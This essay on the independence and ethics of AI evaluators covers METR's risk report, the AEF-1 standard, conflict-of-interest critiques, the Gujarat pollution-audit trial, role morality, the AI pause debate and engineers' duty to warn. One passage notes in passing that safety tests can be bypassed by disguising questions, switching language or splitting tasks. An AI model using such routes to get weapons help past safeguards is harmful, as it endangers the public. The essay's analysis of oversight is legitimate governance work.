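METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, gives unusually direct evidence of the pressure evaluators face when they want future access, because METR described that pressure in a footnote. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and gave it non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote each company a private report, and the company approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, and the companies had no right to approve the final text. METR considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements.

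Each company had the right to withdraw silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its non-public information. If five companies joined a study and the one with the worst safeguards withdrew, the report on the remaining four would make the industry look safer than it is, even if every sentence in it were true. Readers cannot tell from a report written on these terms whether any company withdrew.

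METR also disclosed that its reliance on strong working relationships with companies affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. It said it set "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions, tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies, and sometimes held back unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment."

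Dropping a claim that one can't defend is ordinary care, so this last admission may be less serious than it sounds. Whether METR treated the companies fairly depends on whether it would also have dropped a flattering claim that was equally weak. If it would have, its report was merely cautious. If it held only unflattering claims to that standard, its report favoured the companies in the same way as the evaluator who reran only the bad results. METR does not say which, but it stands by its conclusions and says plainly that the pilot was not meant to provide robust accountability.

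Avoiding comparisons probably did more harm, because an official deciding which company to worry about most would have wanted them. METR may have been right that the companies would not have taken part otherwise, in which case the alternative was no report. Still, METR made these concessions to companies that paid it nothing, so a ban on fees does not remove the pressure to keep companies happy.

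### AEF-1 and the Forum's five conditions

Evaluators have tried to agree on common rules. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of third-party evaluators. In December 2025 the Forum issued AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. Under AEF-1, the system's provider must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially, and the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. Anyone completing the checklist must state, for example, whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the provider or a direct competitor. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* was one of the first evaluations to use the standard.

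In September 2026, after several chief executives had called for embedded evaluators, the Forum published an open letter. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

1. Companies should rely on evaluators that are meaningfully independent and keep full editorial control. No frontier AI company should own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or give them any reward that depends on their findings.
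2. Companies should bring in several evaluators with different views and expertise, and let them say where they disagree with one another or with company staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak to the company's board without a filter, and the company should redact only for a limited time and to protect a few critical interests, such as security and privacy.
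4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, including through lawsuits, and funding should be secure enough that evaluators can risk making such findings.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, including candid private conversations with staff.

More than a hundred people signed, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League. Some signatories, including the chief executive of Transluce and a member of METR's policy staff, work for evaluators that might benefit from the arrangements they recommended. That is a reason to examine the conditions carefully, but most of them would restrict evaluators as well as help them.

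Some of the conditions would address particular pressures. The ban on other significant business would cover a company that buys software from its evaluator or pays it for unrelated research, arrangements that Apollo's published norms do not clearly rule out. OpenAI's funding of a mathematics benchmark by the research group Epoch AI led to a dispute over a broadly similar arrangement. The letter's best remedy for shared belief is its call for different viewpoints. Anthropic has partly answered this call by engaging the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as well as METR.

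Protection from retaliation is meant to reduce the pressure that comes from needing future access and funding, but it will be hard to enforce. A company that dislikes a report can wait until the contract ends and choose another evaluator the next year without explaining why. The fifth condition may even add to the pressure, because people become friends through candid private conversations, but an evaluator without them would miss a great deal.

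### The critics and the replies

Gyges, writing two days before the letter appeared, thought that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic. Besides the tokens, he pointed to METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff had "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shared a research centre with some of them. He argued that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people he was auditing would generally count as conflicted, and that the history of the accountant's managers would matter too. He also rejected Amodei's comparison with the supervisors inside banks. Bank supervisors work for the government and the bank can't remove them, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

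Gyges's point about access is his strongest, because it doesn't depend on anyone's character. He also complained that METR had only about 35 employees while Anthropic had thousands. This is mainly a point about capacity, but it also affects independence, because an evaluator with only three people who understand a subject can't easily recuse two of them. Gyges suggested that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public. That would be a sensible addition to the test METR now applies to itself.

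Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, an Axios report, that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. Critics had also singled out people at METR and elsewhere for their links to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and has helped fund much work on AI risk. Curi also reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack was married to Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and that an Anthropic employee had left to work at METR.

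A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. That timing is relevant, and nothing in the article suggests that the appointment influenced the investigation. AI companies and safety officials said that the research community had always been small and close-knit, and that people from the companies were well suited to judge what models could do. The point about expertise is true, but it only explains why conflicts are common and gives readers no reason to ignore them. Small fields usually let an expert with a conflict give advice and leave the final judgment to someone else.

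Elon Musk proposed that American and Chinese developers review one another's models. Such reviewers would have plenty of expertise and few friends at the companies they reviewed, but they would still have a conflict of interest, because they would gain from finding faults in a rival's model rather than from overlooking them.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1's checklist question about employment leaves gaps because it covers people who work for the developer "simultaneously". An evaluator who left the company last month, has just finished consulting for it or is considering a job offer from it could therefore truthfully answer "No." He contrasts this with the journal *PNAS*, which treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

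He found a similar gap concerning competitors. AEF-1 bars a developer from controlling the evaluator of its own system but does not expressly bar a rival developer from doing so. The evaluator would, however, have to disclose any shares the rival held. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. A panel member with a tie to a company whose drug competes with one being considered may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

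AEF-1's general duty to disclose potential conflicts probably already covers a pending job offer. But specific questions exist because people are poor judges of their own conflicts, and someone who feels sure that a job offer has not influenced her may leave it out in good faith. Adding a question about the past four years and any current job talks would take two lines.

Bak-Coleman's complaint about future access is harder to address with a disclosure form. An evaluator might, for example, give a favourable verdict partly because he fears that the company will not invite him back. He could disclose that fear, but so could every evaluator who needs access, and readers could not tell which of them had let it influence their verdicts. Solving the problem would require limiting the company's power to refuse access.

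His broadest criticism is that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, that those charities fund organisations that describe themselves as independent evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would feel about an evaluator of oil companies funded by charities whose donors had invested in oil. The sums could matter even if no donor interfered. Suppose a donor owns $1 billion of shares in an AI company and gives an evaluator $5 million a year. A report that lowers the share price by 1% would cost the donor $10 million, twice the annual gift.

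Bak-Coleman expects the replies that some of these donors have moved their shares into charitable funds and that former employees have sold theirs. Either step would weaken the person's own financial interest. But if a charitable fund holds the shares and also supports evaluators, the money available to evaluators still rises and falls with the company's share price. He also says his argument is about structure and perception, not anyone's intentions. This makes it hard to refute by pointing to honest people, but also hard to confirm, since financial links do not show that anyone changed a verdict.

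It may be unclear which verdict a shareholder would want, since evidence of rapid progress might attract investors but also worry regulators. Chan and Huamani (2026) noted in the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR published its November assessment while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, possibly in the biggest such sale ever. Evaluators could at least list their large donors' known stakes in AI companies and let readers decide how much those stakes matter.

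Cotra's proposal to publish the evidence indirectly addresses all of these critics' concerns, because readers who can check an argument have less need to know about the evaluator's personal ties. It doesn't help when the evidence is redacted, which is when those ties matter most.

### The Gujarat experiment

Most arguments about conflicts of interest rely on analogy, but Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in the field. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential in Gujarat, India, have had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. The system had many of the safeguards that critics want for AI. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors for inaccurate reports. But the plants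 still chose and paid their auditors, and the regulators, auditors and plants all privately agreed that the reports were unreliable.

The experiment lasted two years and included 473 plants in two heavily industrial regions. The researchers randomly put half of the plants in each region into a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
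- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- From the start of the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the repeated ones.

Near the end of the second year, the same agencies repeated readings at a random sample of plants under the old system. In 29% of cases, the auditor had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings fell just below it. Under the new system, these false reports fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Many auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at plants under the new one. This suggests that the improvement came from the incentives and not from finding more honest people.

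Plants in the new system also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a survey about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants made the largest reductions. The researchers think this happened because plants expected the regulator to receive accurate reports. The regulator tended to save its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so the worst polluters had the most to fear.

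The trial does not show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together, though they found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped by itself. The trial also concerned invented readings, a cruder problem than the leniency towards friends that AI evaluators are more likely to face. Plants in the old system paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below what a proper audit cost for most of them, so some auditors probably never took all the readings.

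The result is still relevant to honest bias. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier work by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others, who suggested that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in their clients' interests. In Gujarat, better incentives overcame whatever ties auditors had with plants. The researchers caution that their findings may not apply to other industries.

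### What AI evaluation lacks

AI evaluation has no equivalent of the Gujarat system's random assignment. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by evaluators they select. This is slightly overstated, since METR has tested Chinese models uninvited, but it is close to true for unreleased models. The federation wants a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. A simple lottery would be harder to run than in Gujarat, because a team that studies biological weapons can't replace one that studies scheming. The clearinghouse could instead choose among the qualified teams for each subject, without giving the company a veto.

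There is no central pool of money either. Donations keep METR's income from depending on any one company's approval, but most evaluators could not raise as much. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the first money. That would stop a single company from cutting off funding to an evaluator it disliked. But the Forum is an industry body, so the companies could still do this together unless someone else decided who received the money.

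No one routinely sends a second team to repeat part of an evaluation. This would be fairly easy for test scores, since another evaluator could rerun a random fifth of the tests on the same model and regrade the transcripts without seeing the original grades. Repeating part of an assessment like METR's in November would be expensive, and outsiders can't do it while most of the key evidence remains secret.

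Paying for accuracy is the hardest feature to copy. In Gujarat, a second measurement showed whether the first was right, but nobody can check an estimated 2% risk of catastrophe by measuring it again a fortnight later. A fund could pay accuracy bonuses only for the parts of an evaluation that can be checked, and it would have to make sure that evaluators did not neglect the rest.

The Gujarat plants also faced a regulator that could fine them, close them or cut off their water and electricity, and a plant could not escape the system by dismissing its auditor. An AI company that gives evaluators access voluntarily can stop doing so, as METR acknowledged when it offered a silent exit. A law could remove that option by requiring companies to admit an evaluator they had not chosen.

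## Professional roles and the refusal of clients

As long as no law obliges AI companies to admit evaluators, companies and evaluators can choose each other, and an evaluator can refuse a client. Suppose a company asks her to test a system that she thinks nobody should build. She might accept and say, "I only evaluate," meaning that she is responsible for the accuracy of her report and the client is responsible for the system. This excuse, whose best-known version is the lawyer's, relies on role morality, the idea that a professional role can permit or require acts that would otherwise be wrong, or forbid acts that would otherwise be allowed.

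### The lawyer's excuse

Philosophers usually describe the lawyer's role with two principles. Partisanship means that a lawyer does everything the law allows to help her client win. Non-accountability means that she is not morally responsible for the client's goals, or for the lawful methods she uses to reach them. Suppose a rich man borrowed money from an employee years ago and never repaid it, and the time limit for suing him has passed. His lawyer may use the time limit to defeat the employee's claim. By these principles she does nothing wrong by doing so, though people would think badly of a friend who helped him keep the money.

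Richard Wasserstrom, a philosopher and former government lawyer, criticised this view in *Lawyers as Professionals* (1975), soon after the Watergate scandal disgraced many of the lawyers around President Nixon. He examined how a role can make ordinary moral considerations irrelevant. A teaching handout from MIT OpenCourseWare gives two of his examples: parents who favour their own children over needier ones, and scientists who pursue knowledge without considering what people will do with it. Lawyers troubled him more, and Lee's *Roles and Moral Irrelevance* quotes his description of their "required indifference to a wide variety of ends and consequences".

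Wasserstrom accepted this indifference in criminal defense lawyers, because the state is much stronger than the accused and its punishments are severe. He doubted that it suited lawyers in general. One of his examples was a client who wants to disinherit her children because they opposed the Vietnam War, and a lawyer who drafts that will is not protecting anyone from the state.

He also thought that lawyers differed from doctors. *Lawyer Distinguished From Other Professionals* reproduces remarks in which he wrote that trying to cure disease is good in itself, while trying to win every lawsuit is not, and that an advocate "directly says and affirms things". An AI evaluator resembles both in some ways. Finding out whether a machine is dangerous seems good in itself, like trying to cure a disease. But she also affirms things, and she asks readers to believe her, whereas nobody expects an advocate's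 speech to be the advocate's personal opinion.

Other scholars think Wasserstrom expected the wrong thing of lawyers. According to *Moral Judgment and Professional Legitimation*, lawyers' expertise lies more in applying legal norms than in exercising ethical discretion. A defender of this view could say that legislators have already weighed the employee's claim against the benefit of letting old disputes rest, and that a lawyer who refused to use the time limit would be putting her own opinion above theirs. This reply is reasonable where legislators have considered the question, but they have not considered most of the questions that AI evaluators face. An evaluator who says she is following the rules of her role may therefore be following rules that she or her client wrote.

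### Institutions behind the role

Lawyers can be one-sided because other people correct for it. A contributor to AskPhilosophers, a website where philosophers answer readers' questions, compares them with football players, who make a match exciting by trying to win rather than by aiming for excitement. The theory is that a court similarly reaches a fair result when each lawyer concentrates on winning. The contributor adds that players are still not allowed to bribe the referee, and that the lawyer's role becomes harder to defend when her tactics hurt innocent third parties, who may have no lawyer in the case.

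In *Lawyers and Justice* (1988), David Luban argued that a lawyer's appeal to her role is only as good an excuse as the adversary system behind it. The lawyer justifies an act by a duty of her role, the duty by the role, the role by the institution, and the institution by the good it does. If the institution does only modest good, it cannot excuse serious harm. Luban thought the adversary system was well justified in criminal trials, where it protects individuals from the state. In most civil cases he found only a pragmatic justification, that the alternatives are not clearly better and replacing the system would be disruptive. This is reason enough to keep the system, but it is too weak to excuse a lawyer for ruining an innocent person.

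Arthur Applbaum's *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999) uses a harsher test case, Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris. Sanson executed criminals for Louis XVI, executed the king himself for the revolutionaries in 1793, and then executed revolutionaries as successive factions lost power. He could offer most of the excuses that lawyers offer. He was skilled, bore his victims no malice, and followed lawful orders, and if he had resigned, a mob might have killed them more cruelly. Anyone who accepts these excuses from a lawyer has to explain why they don't also excuse Sanson.

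Luban's test partly explains this. In June 1794 the revolutionary government took away accused people's right to a defence lawyer. Sanson's duties stayed the same, but only the trials had justified them, and the trials had become a formality. Applbaum also argued that the ordinary description of an act still applies when someone performs it in a professional role. Sanson performed the duties of his office, and he also killed people. Likewise, an evaluator who persuades a government to adopt a dangerous system through a favourable report has both evaluated the system and helped put it into use.

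### The public watchdog

Financial auditors also work for paying clients, but American law gives them nearly the opposite role to lawyers. In the early 1980s the US tax authority sought papers in which the accounting firm Arthur Young had estimated how much more tax its client, the oil company Amerada Hess, might have to pay. A lower court had protected the papers, much as courts protect a lawyer's notes for a case. In *United States v. Arthur Young* (1984), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that protection. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that a lawyer is a loyal representative who presents the client's case in the best light, while an auditor who certifies a company's public accounts is a "public watchdog" who owes "ultimate allegiance" to its creditors, its shareholders and the investing public.

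An evaluator who publishes a verdict on an AI system is much more like an auditor than a lawyer, because outsiders rely on her verdict, no second evaluator argues the opposite case, and no judge chooses between them. Some evaluators do different work, such as attacking a company's safeguards in private so that the company can repair them. They are more like consultants, who owe the client confidentiality and honest advice. A company can mention this private work in public and let readers assume that it passed an audit, so evaluators should settle in the contract which kind of work they are doing and what the company may say about it.

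The auditor's version of "I only evaluate" is better than the lawyer's. A tobacco company's auditor does not have to approve of cigarettes, because accurate accounts of a harmful company are as useful to the people suing it as to its shareholders. An evaluator could make the same argument about a reckless AI company, since the public needs an accurate report on its model even more if the model is dangerous.

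But by Luban's test, the auditor's excuse is also only as good as the arrangements that bring her verdict to people who can use it. In the United States, a company generally cannot sell shares to the public without audited accounts, and since the early 2000s a special board has inspected the auditors of listed companies. If one of those auditors resigns, the company must promptly tell the regulator and disclose any recent disagreements with the auditor, who then writes a letter saying whether the company's disclosure is accurate. Because these disclosures are public, a resignation serves as a warning. These arrangements are far from perfect, and many of them exist because Arthur Andersen had approved the accounts of the energy company Enron before it collapsed in 2001.

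AI evaluators have hardly any of this. The six companies that signed the White House Accord have made only a voluntary promise to hire external auditors. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists testing, auditing and embedded evaluators among the principles that Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed for legislation at the end of November. If Congress enacted these principles, evaluators would have institutional backing.

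For now, an evaluator can stop working with a company without anyone noticing. She also cannot assume that a court or regulator will catch whatever she leaves out, so she is responsible for more than a lawyer is. She has to consider who will read the report, what they will take it to mean and whether they can act on it. She could ask for contract terms that do some of what the law does for auditors, such as the right to announce her withdrawal and to say whether she disagreed with the company.

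### Whether someone worse would do it

People who take jobs they disapprove of often say that someone worse would do them otherwise. Bernard Williams gave the standard example in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), a debate with J. J. C. Smart. George, a chemist with small children and poor health, cannot find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague points out that the laboratory will carry on whatever George does, and that the next candidate would pursue the research with much more zeal. The replacement argument runs as follows:

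1. If George refuses, someone else will take the job.
2. That person would do more harm in it than George would.
3. So more harm will follow if George refuses.
4. People should do whatever leads to the least harm.
5. So George should take the job.

The first premise is usually a guess. Let h be the harm if George takes the job, H the greater harm if the zealot takes it, and r the chance that the laboratory fills the post if George refuses. Assume that an empty post does no harm. Refusing then leads to less expected harm when rH < h, or

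r < h/H.

If h is 80 and H is 100, George should refuse unless the chance of a replacement is more than 80%. People with rare skills often can't be that sure they would be replaced, and the person assuring them of it may be trying to hire them.

Williams objected to the fourth premise. He thought George was specially responsible for his own actions, rather than for other people's. In his view, a theory attacks George's integrity if it requires him to abandon his deepest commitments whenever other people's plans make that efficient. A utilitarian can answer that George's integrity won't help the people whom the zealot's weapons kill. This answer is powerful if George could delay the research by years, but not if he would only do the same experiments with less enthusiasm.

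The argument also applies to too many people. Suppose ten chemists are qualified for the job. All think the laboratory should close, and each believes the other nine would be more zealous than she is. Each then has a reason to accept, so the laboratory can hire as many of them as it likes, even though it could hire none if they trusted one another enough to refuse together.

### Credibility and complicity

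People who oppose taking part often rely on the legitimation argument. A respected person who joins a project makes it look respectable, so others trust it, join it or stop opposing it. George's laboratory has little use for his reputation, because nerve gas is equally deadly whoever makes it. An evaluator's reputation matters much more, since a report changes decisions only if readers trust its author.

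This makes the replacement argument weaker for evaluators than for chemists. Suppose a misleading report from a respected evaluator would reassure 80 out of 100 officials, and the same report from an obscure firm would reassure 30. If the respected evaluator refuses and the obscure firm takes the job, 50 fewer officials will be misled. But her reputation also makes her criticism more persuasive. If she is free to publish what she finds, a damning report might alarm 80 officials instead of 30. So the legitimation argument is much weaker when she controls the report than when the client does.

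Chiara Lepora, a doctor who had worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin studied such choices in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). One of their cases is the Rwandan refugee camps in Zaire in 1994, where leaders of the genocide were in control and diverted some of the aid. The charity's French section left in protest, while other sections stayed longer to treat the sick.

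Lepora and Goodin assess how much blame a contributor deserves by asking about four things:

- Badness: how serious the main wrong is.
- Responsibility: whether the contributor acted freely, and whether she knew that she was contributing and that the main act was wrong.
- Contribution: how essential her act was, how close it was to the wrong, and whether anyone could reverse it.
- Shared purpose: how far she wanted what the wrongdoer wanted.

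Roughly, they multiply the first three factors together, so a negligible contribution to a terrible wrong brings little blame, and then add an amount for shared purpose. They also hold that complicity is sometimes right. A doctor in the camps could bear some blame for helping to sustain the killers and still be right to stay, if enough patients would otherwise have died.

### A test too narrow for its claim

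Suppose a company wants an evaluator to ask its model 500 direct questions in English about making biological weapons. The company plans to announce that independent experts found the model safe from misuse. The evaluator could run the test honestly and report the score correctly, but the test would not show whether someone could get help making a weapon by disguising the questions, asking them in another language or splitting the task into innocent-looking parts.

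She is free to refuse and knows about the plan, so her responsibility is high. Her contribution is also high, because the announcement would be worth little without her. She may not share the company's purpose, but that would reduce her blame only a little. She could reverse the damage only if her contract let her correct the company in public.

An evaluator can ask the company to pay for a wider test or make a narrower claim before she refuses the work. Standard practice allows financial auditors to qualify their opinion, or decline to give one and explain why, if a client prevents them from examining something important. An evaluator could similarly write a sentence that the company must print whenever it mentions her work, such as "The model refused 490 of 500 direct questions in English, and we did not test indirect ones."

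If the company rejects both the wider test and the sentence, it probably wants readers to misunderstand, and she should refuse the job. Apollo Research, for example, has a rule against work that misrepresents its research. A less careful firm may take the job, but the company will have to make its announcement without her name.

### A military client

Suppose a defence ministry asks an evaluator to measure how often a system that picks out targets in drone video mistakes ambulances for military trucks. If she is a pacifist, she is in much the same position as George. She could say she is only testing the weapon, not building it, but commanders may be waiting for her figure before they use it, which would make her contribution essential. Her work could also save lives. If she finds that the system misidentifies one ambulance in twenty, the ministry may repair it, whereas a careless evaluator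 might have reported one in a hundred.

An evaluator who thinks that some wars are just needs to know what the ministry will do with her results. Many states promised, in a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, to check whether new weapons would be lawful. If her figures go to lawyers who can reject the system, their review works something like a court, and her excuse is fairly good by Luban's test. If a general can ignore the figures and keep them secret, she has almost no excuse beyond the hope that he will pay attention. She also can't be a public watchdog if her results are classified, though she could agree to the work only if a committee of legislators receives them.

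Sanson served whoever held power, which also raises the question of whether she would do the same work for the next government. An election can change who gives the orders while her contract is still running, and a system that recognises military trucks may need only a little more training to recognise protesters' cars. She could agree to test one system for one stated use and reserve the right to leave if the use changes.

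Refusal also has a drawback. If everyone who worries about civilian deaths turns down military work, the ministry will get all its evaluations from people who worry less. The older chemist's prediction would then be correct partly because people like George had refused. This does not oblige a pacifist to accept the job, but other evaluators should hesitate before shunning a colleague who does.

### Safety work at a company that should stop

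Some safety researchers work, or are considering working, for AI companies that they think should stop developing more powerful systems. Worry about the pace of development is common even among the companies' leaders. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as believing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". In November 2026, several prominent writers on AI risk disagreed publicly about what such researchers should do.

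Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, began the dispute with *Against SURA*. He rejects a view he calls SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his definition in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Under SURA, companies that take AI risk seriously must stop even if they expect their rivals to race on, and countries should restrict AI even if other countries do not. Employees who take the risk seriously should also quit, even if they work on safety and think their company is better than its competitors.

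Alexander does support a pause. He had complained in the spring, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 427*, of people "falsely claiming that a pause has to be unilateral." His first choice, which he calls Plan A, is a global pause. But he thinks it probably won't happen, and in that case he hopes for Plan C, in which the companies that care most about alignment get ahead of the others and use their lead to make AI safe. Plan C requires careful people inside those companies, so he thinks urging them to resign would wreck it.

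This is the replacement argument again, and other people apply it to whole companies. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, reasons that precautions are costly and that a company can afford them only while it has a lead. If the leading companies paused, those behind would catch up, and companies would adopt riskier strategies. (Mechanize, a company that was hiring software engineers, sponsored the post, and Decker promised that his views were independent of it.)

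Mowshowitz thinks people who are helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason to stay. He agrees that a global pause may well fail and that much of humanity's chance lies in Plan C, and he calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks people who resign and raise the alarm help bring about a pause. He also expects that reasonable versions of SURA would help even Plan C, though he is not certain.

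Some invented figures show why it is hard to settle whether a safety researcher should stay in her job or resign publicly. Suppose the chance of a global pause is 20%, and humanity's chance of survival is 90% with a pause and 60% without one. If she stays, her work raises the 60% to 60.05%. Since there is an 80% chance of no pause, this adds 0.04 percentage points to the overall chance of survival. If she resigns and raises the chance of a pause to 20.1%, she adds 0.1% of the 30-point difference, or 0.03 points, so staying is slightly better. If she raises it to 20.2%, she adds 0.06 points, and resigning is better. The choice depends on a difference of a tenth of a percentage point, and nobody can estimate one person's influence on world politics that precisely.

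Geoffrey Irving, who has been chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, thinks that Alexander attacked a weak version of the proposal for a unilateral pause (*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, 2026). In Irving's version, one company stops its frontier training runs, defines the pause in whatever way suits its own teams, and resumes training if no other company pauses. It moves staff to alignment and product work instead of firing them. Irving also denies that companies would always find a conditional pause easier to agree to than an unconditional one. A conditional promise commits them to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals are doing, which companies tend not to do.

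Irving's own plan has a milder form of this problem, because the paused company must eventually judge whether others have followed. But if it judges wrongly, it can restart or pause again. The plan also answers much of Decker's argument, since the company would give up only part of its lead if nobody joined. SURA combines the question of whether a company should stop with the question of whether its researchers should leave, and Irving's plan separates them. A researcher can believe that her company should stop and that she should stay, because a paused company would still need safety researchers, and probably more of them.

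Anthropic has since taken the more limited step of delaying pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model. At the end of November, Amodei wrote that the delay was at least six weeks and was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him as calling the delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It suggests that a leading company can slow down alone, at least briefly.

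However, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagrees. He would pause as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. He would resume only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as he could without losing to China.

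Other critics think Plan C is wrong even if it might work. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that it fails the golden rule, which Alexander had defended for years. If every company that thinks it is the good one speeds up to stay ahead of the bad ones, together they will produce the race they all say they fear, which is the same mistake the ten chemists made.

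Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes Alexander's reply that he wants a bargain first, but that the better side does not have to surrender if the bargain fails. Alexander says that war is evil but that he would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. Pace suggests a different comparison. In it, some Mexican drug cartels are planning to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens plans to do so first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it foils the cartels' plan, should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

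These comparisons rest on different assumptions about what happens if the better side wins. If Ukraine drives out the invaders, its army is no danger to Ukrainians. But a superintelligent AI might be as dangerous to the careful company that built it as a rival's would have been. Alexander's case for staying therefore depends on how much safer the careful company's AI would be. If it would be much safer, a good safety researcher should probably stay and try to make it safer still. If it would be hardly any safer, Plan C has little to offer, and she has lost her main reason to stay.

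A researcher inside the company can learn more about this difference than almost anyone outside it, and she can see what her own work contributes. If the company changes its training because of her results, she is probably reducing the danger, but if it mentions her team in every announcement and ignores its advice, she is mostly giving it credibility. Before she starts, she could write down what would make her leave, such as the company training a new model after her team had advised against it, and give a copy to a friend who works elsewhere. Without such a condition, she could use the replacement argument to justify staying year after year.

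## The engineer's duty to warn

A researcher who leaves a company that ignored her warnings still knows about the danger, but the people at risk may not. Written rules cover engineers in this position, and philosophers have argued for more than forty years about what they owe the public.

### Public safety and the client

The US National Society of Professional Engineers' *Code of Ethics for Engineers* requires members to act for each employer or client "as faithful agents or trustees", but also to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public." The word "paramount" means that public safety takes priority when these duties conflict. An engineer may design an ugly bridge if her client wants one, but she may not design a bridge that she expects to collapse.

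If someone overrules an engineer's judgement in circumstances that endanger life or property, the code says she must notify her employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate." Objecting at a meeting and going back to work isn't enough. The rule doesn't name the authority or mention the press, and it doesn't require her to prove that she is right.

Engineers must also keep a client's information confidential, "except as authorized or required by law or this Code." Since the code requires engineers to give a warning when lives are in danger, a promise of confidentiality does not excuse silence. The society's Board of Ethical Review took this view in 1989, in a case about an engineer who inspected an apartment building for an owner who wanted to sell it. He had agreed to keep his report confidential. He found the structure sound, but the owner told him that the electrical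 and mechanical systems violated safety codes. The engineer mentioned this briefly in his report and told nobody else. The board concluded that he should have told the public authorities, even though those systems were outside his expertise.

In another case, two engineers believed that an organisation's plans endangered public health. NSPE's board thought they should formally warn both the organisation and the state regulator. If the organisation kept to its plans, the engineers had "an obligation to further pursue the matter." Engineers who raise such concerns can lose their jobs. The board has also considered the case of an engineer whose supervisor fired him for insubordination after he contacted a federal agency.

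### The night before the Challenger launch

Roger Boisjoly was a mechanical engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters. Each booster came in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. After a cold-weather launch in January 1985, Boisjoly found soot between the two rings, which meant that gas had got past the first one. He suspected that cold made the rubber too stiff to seal quickly. In July he warned Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, Bob Lund, that a failed joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". The company set up a small team to work on the seals, but Boisjoly complained that it got little support.

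On January 27, 1986, the forecast for the next morning's launch of the shuttle Challenger was below freezing. Thiokol's engineers explained their worries to NASA in a teleconference, and the company officially recommended delaying the launch until the temperature was at least 53°F (12°C), that of the coldest launch so far. According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, NASA officials challenged inconsistencies in the data, and gas had also leaked past an O-ring on a launch at 75°F, which seemed to undermine the link with cold.

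Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion. One of them told Lund to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management one", and the managers recommended launching without the engineers' agreement. They feared that NASA, their client, would find a second supplier of boosters, according to the Online Ethics Center. Boisjoly recalled there that NASA accepted the new recommendation "without any probing discussion" and that he left the room "feeling badly defeated." The next morning a joint leaked, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

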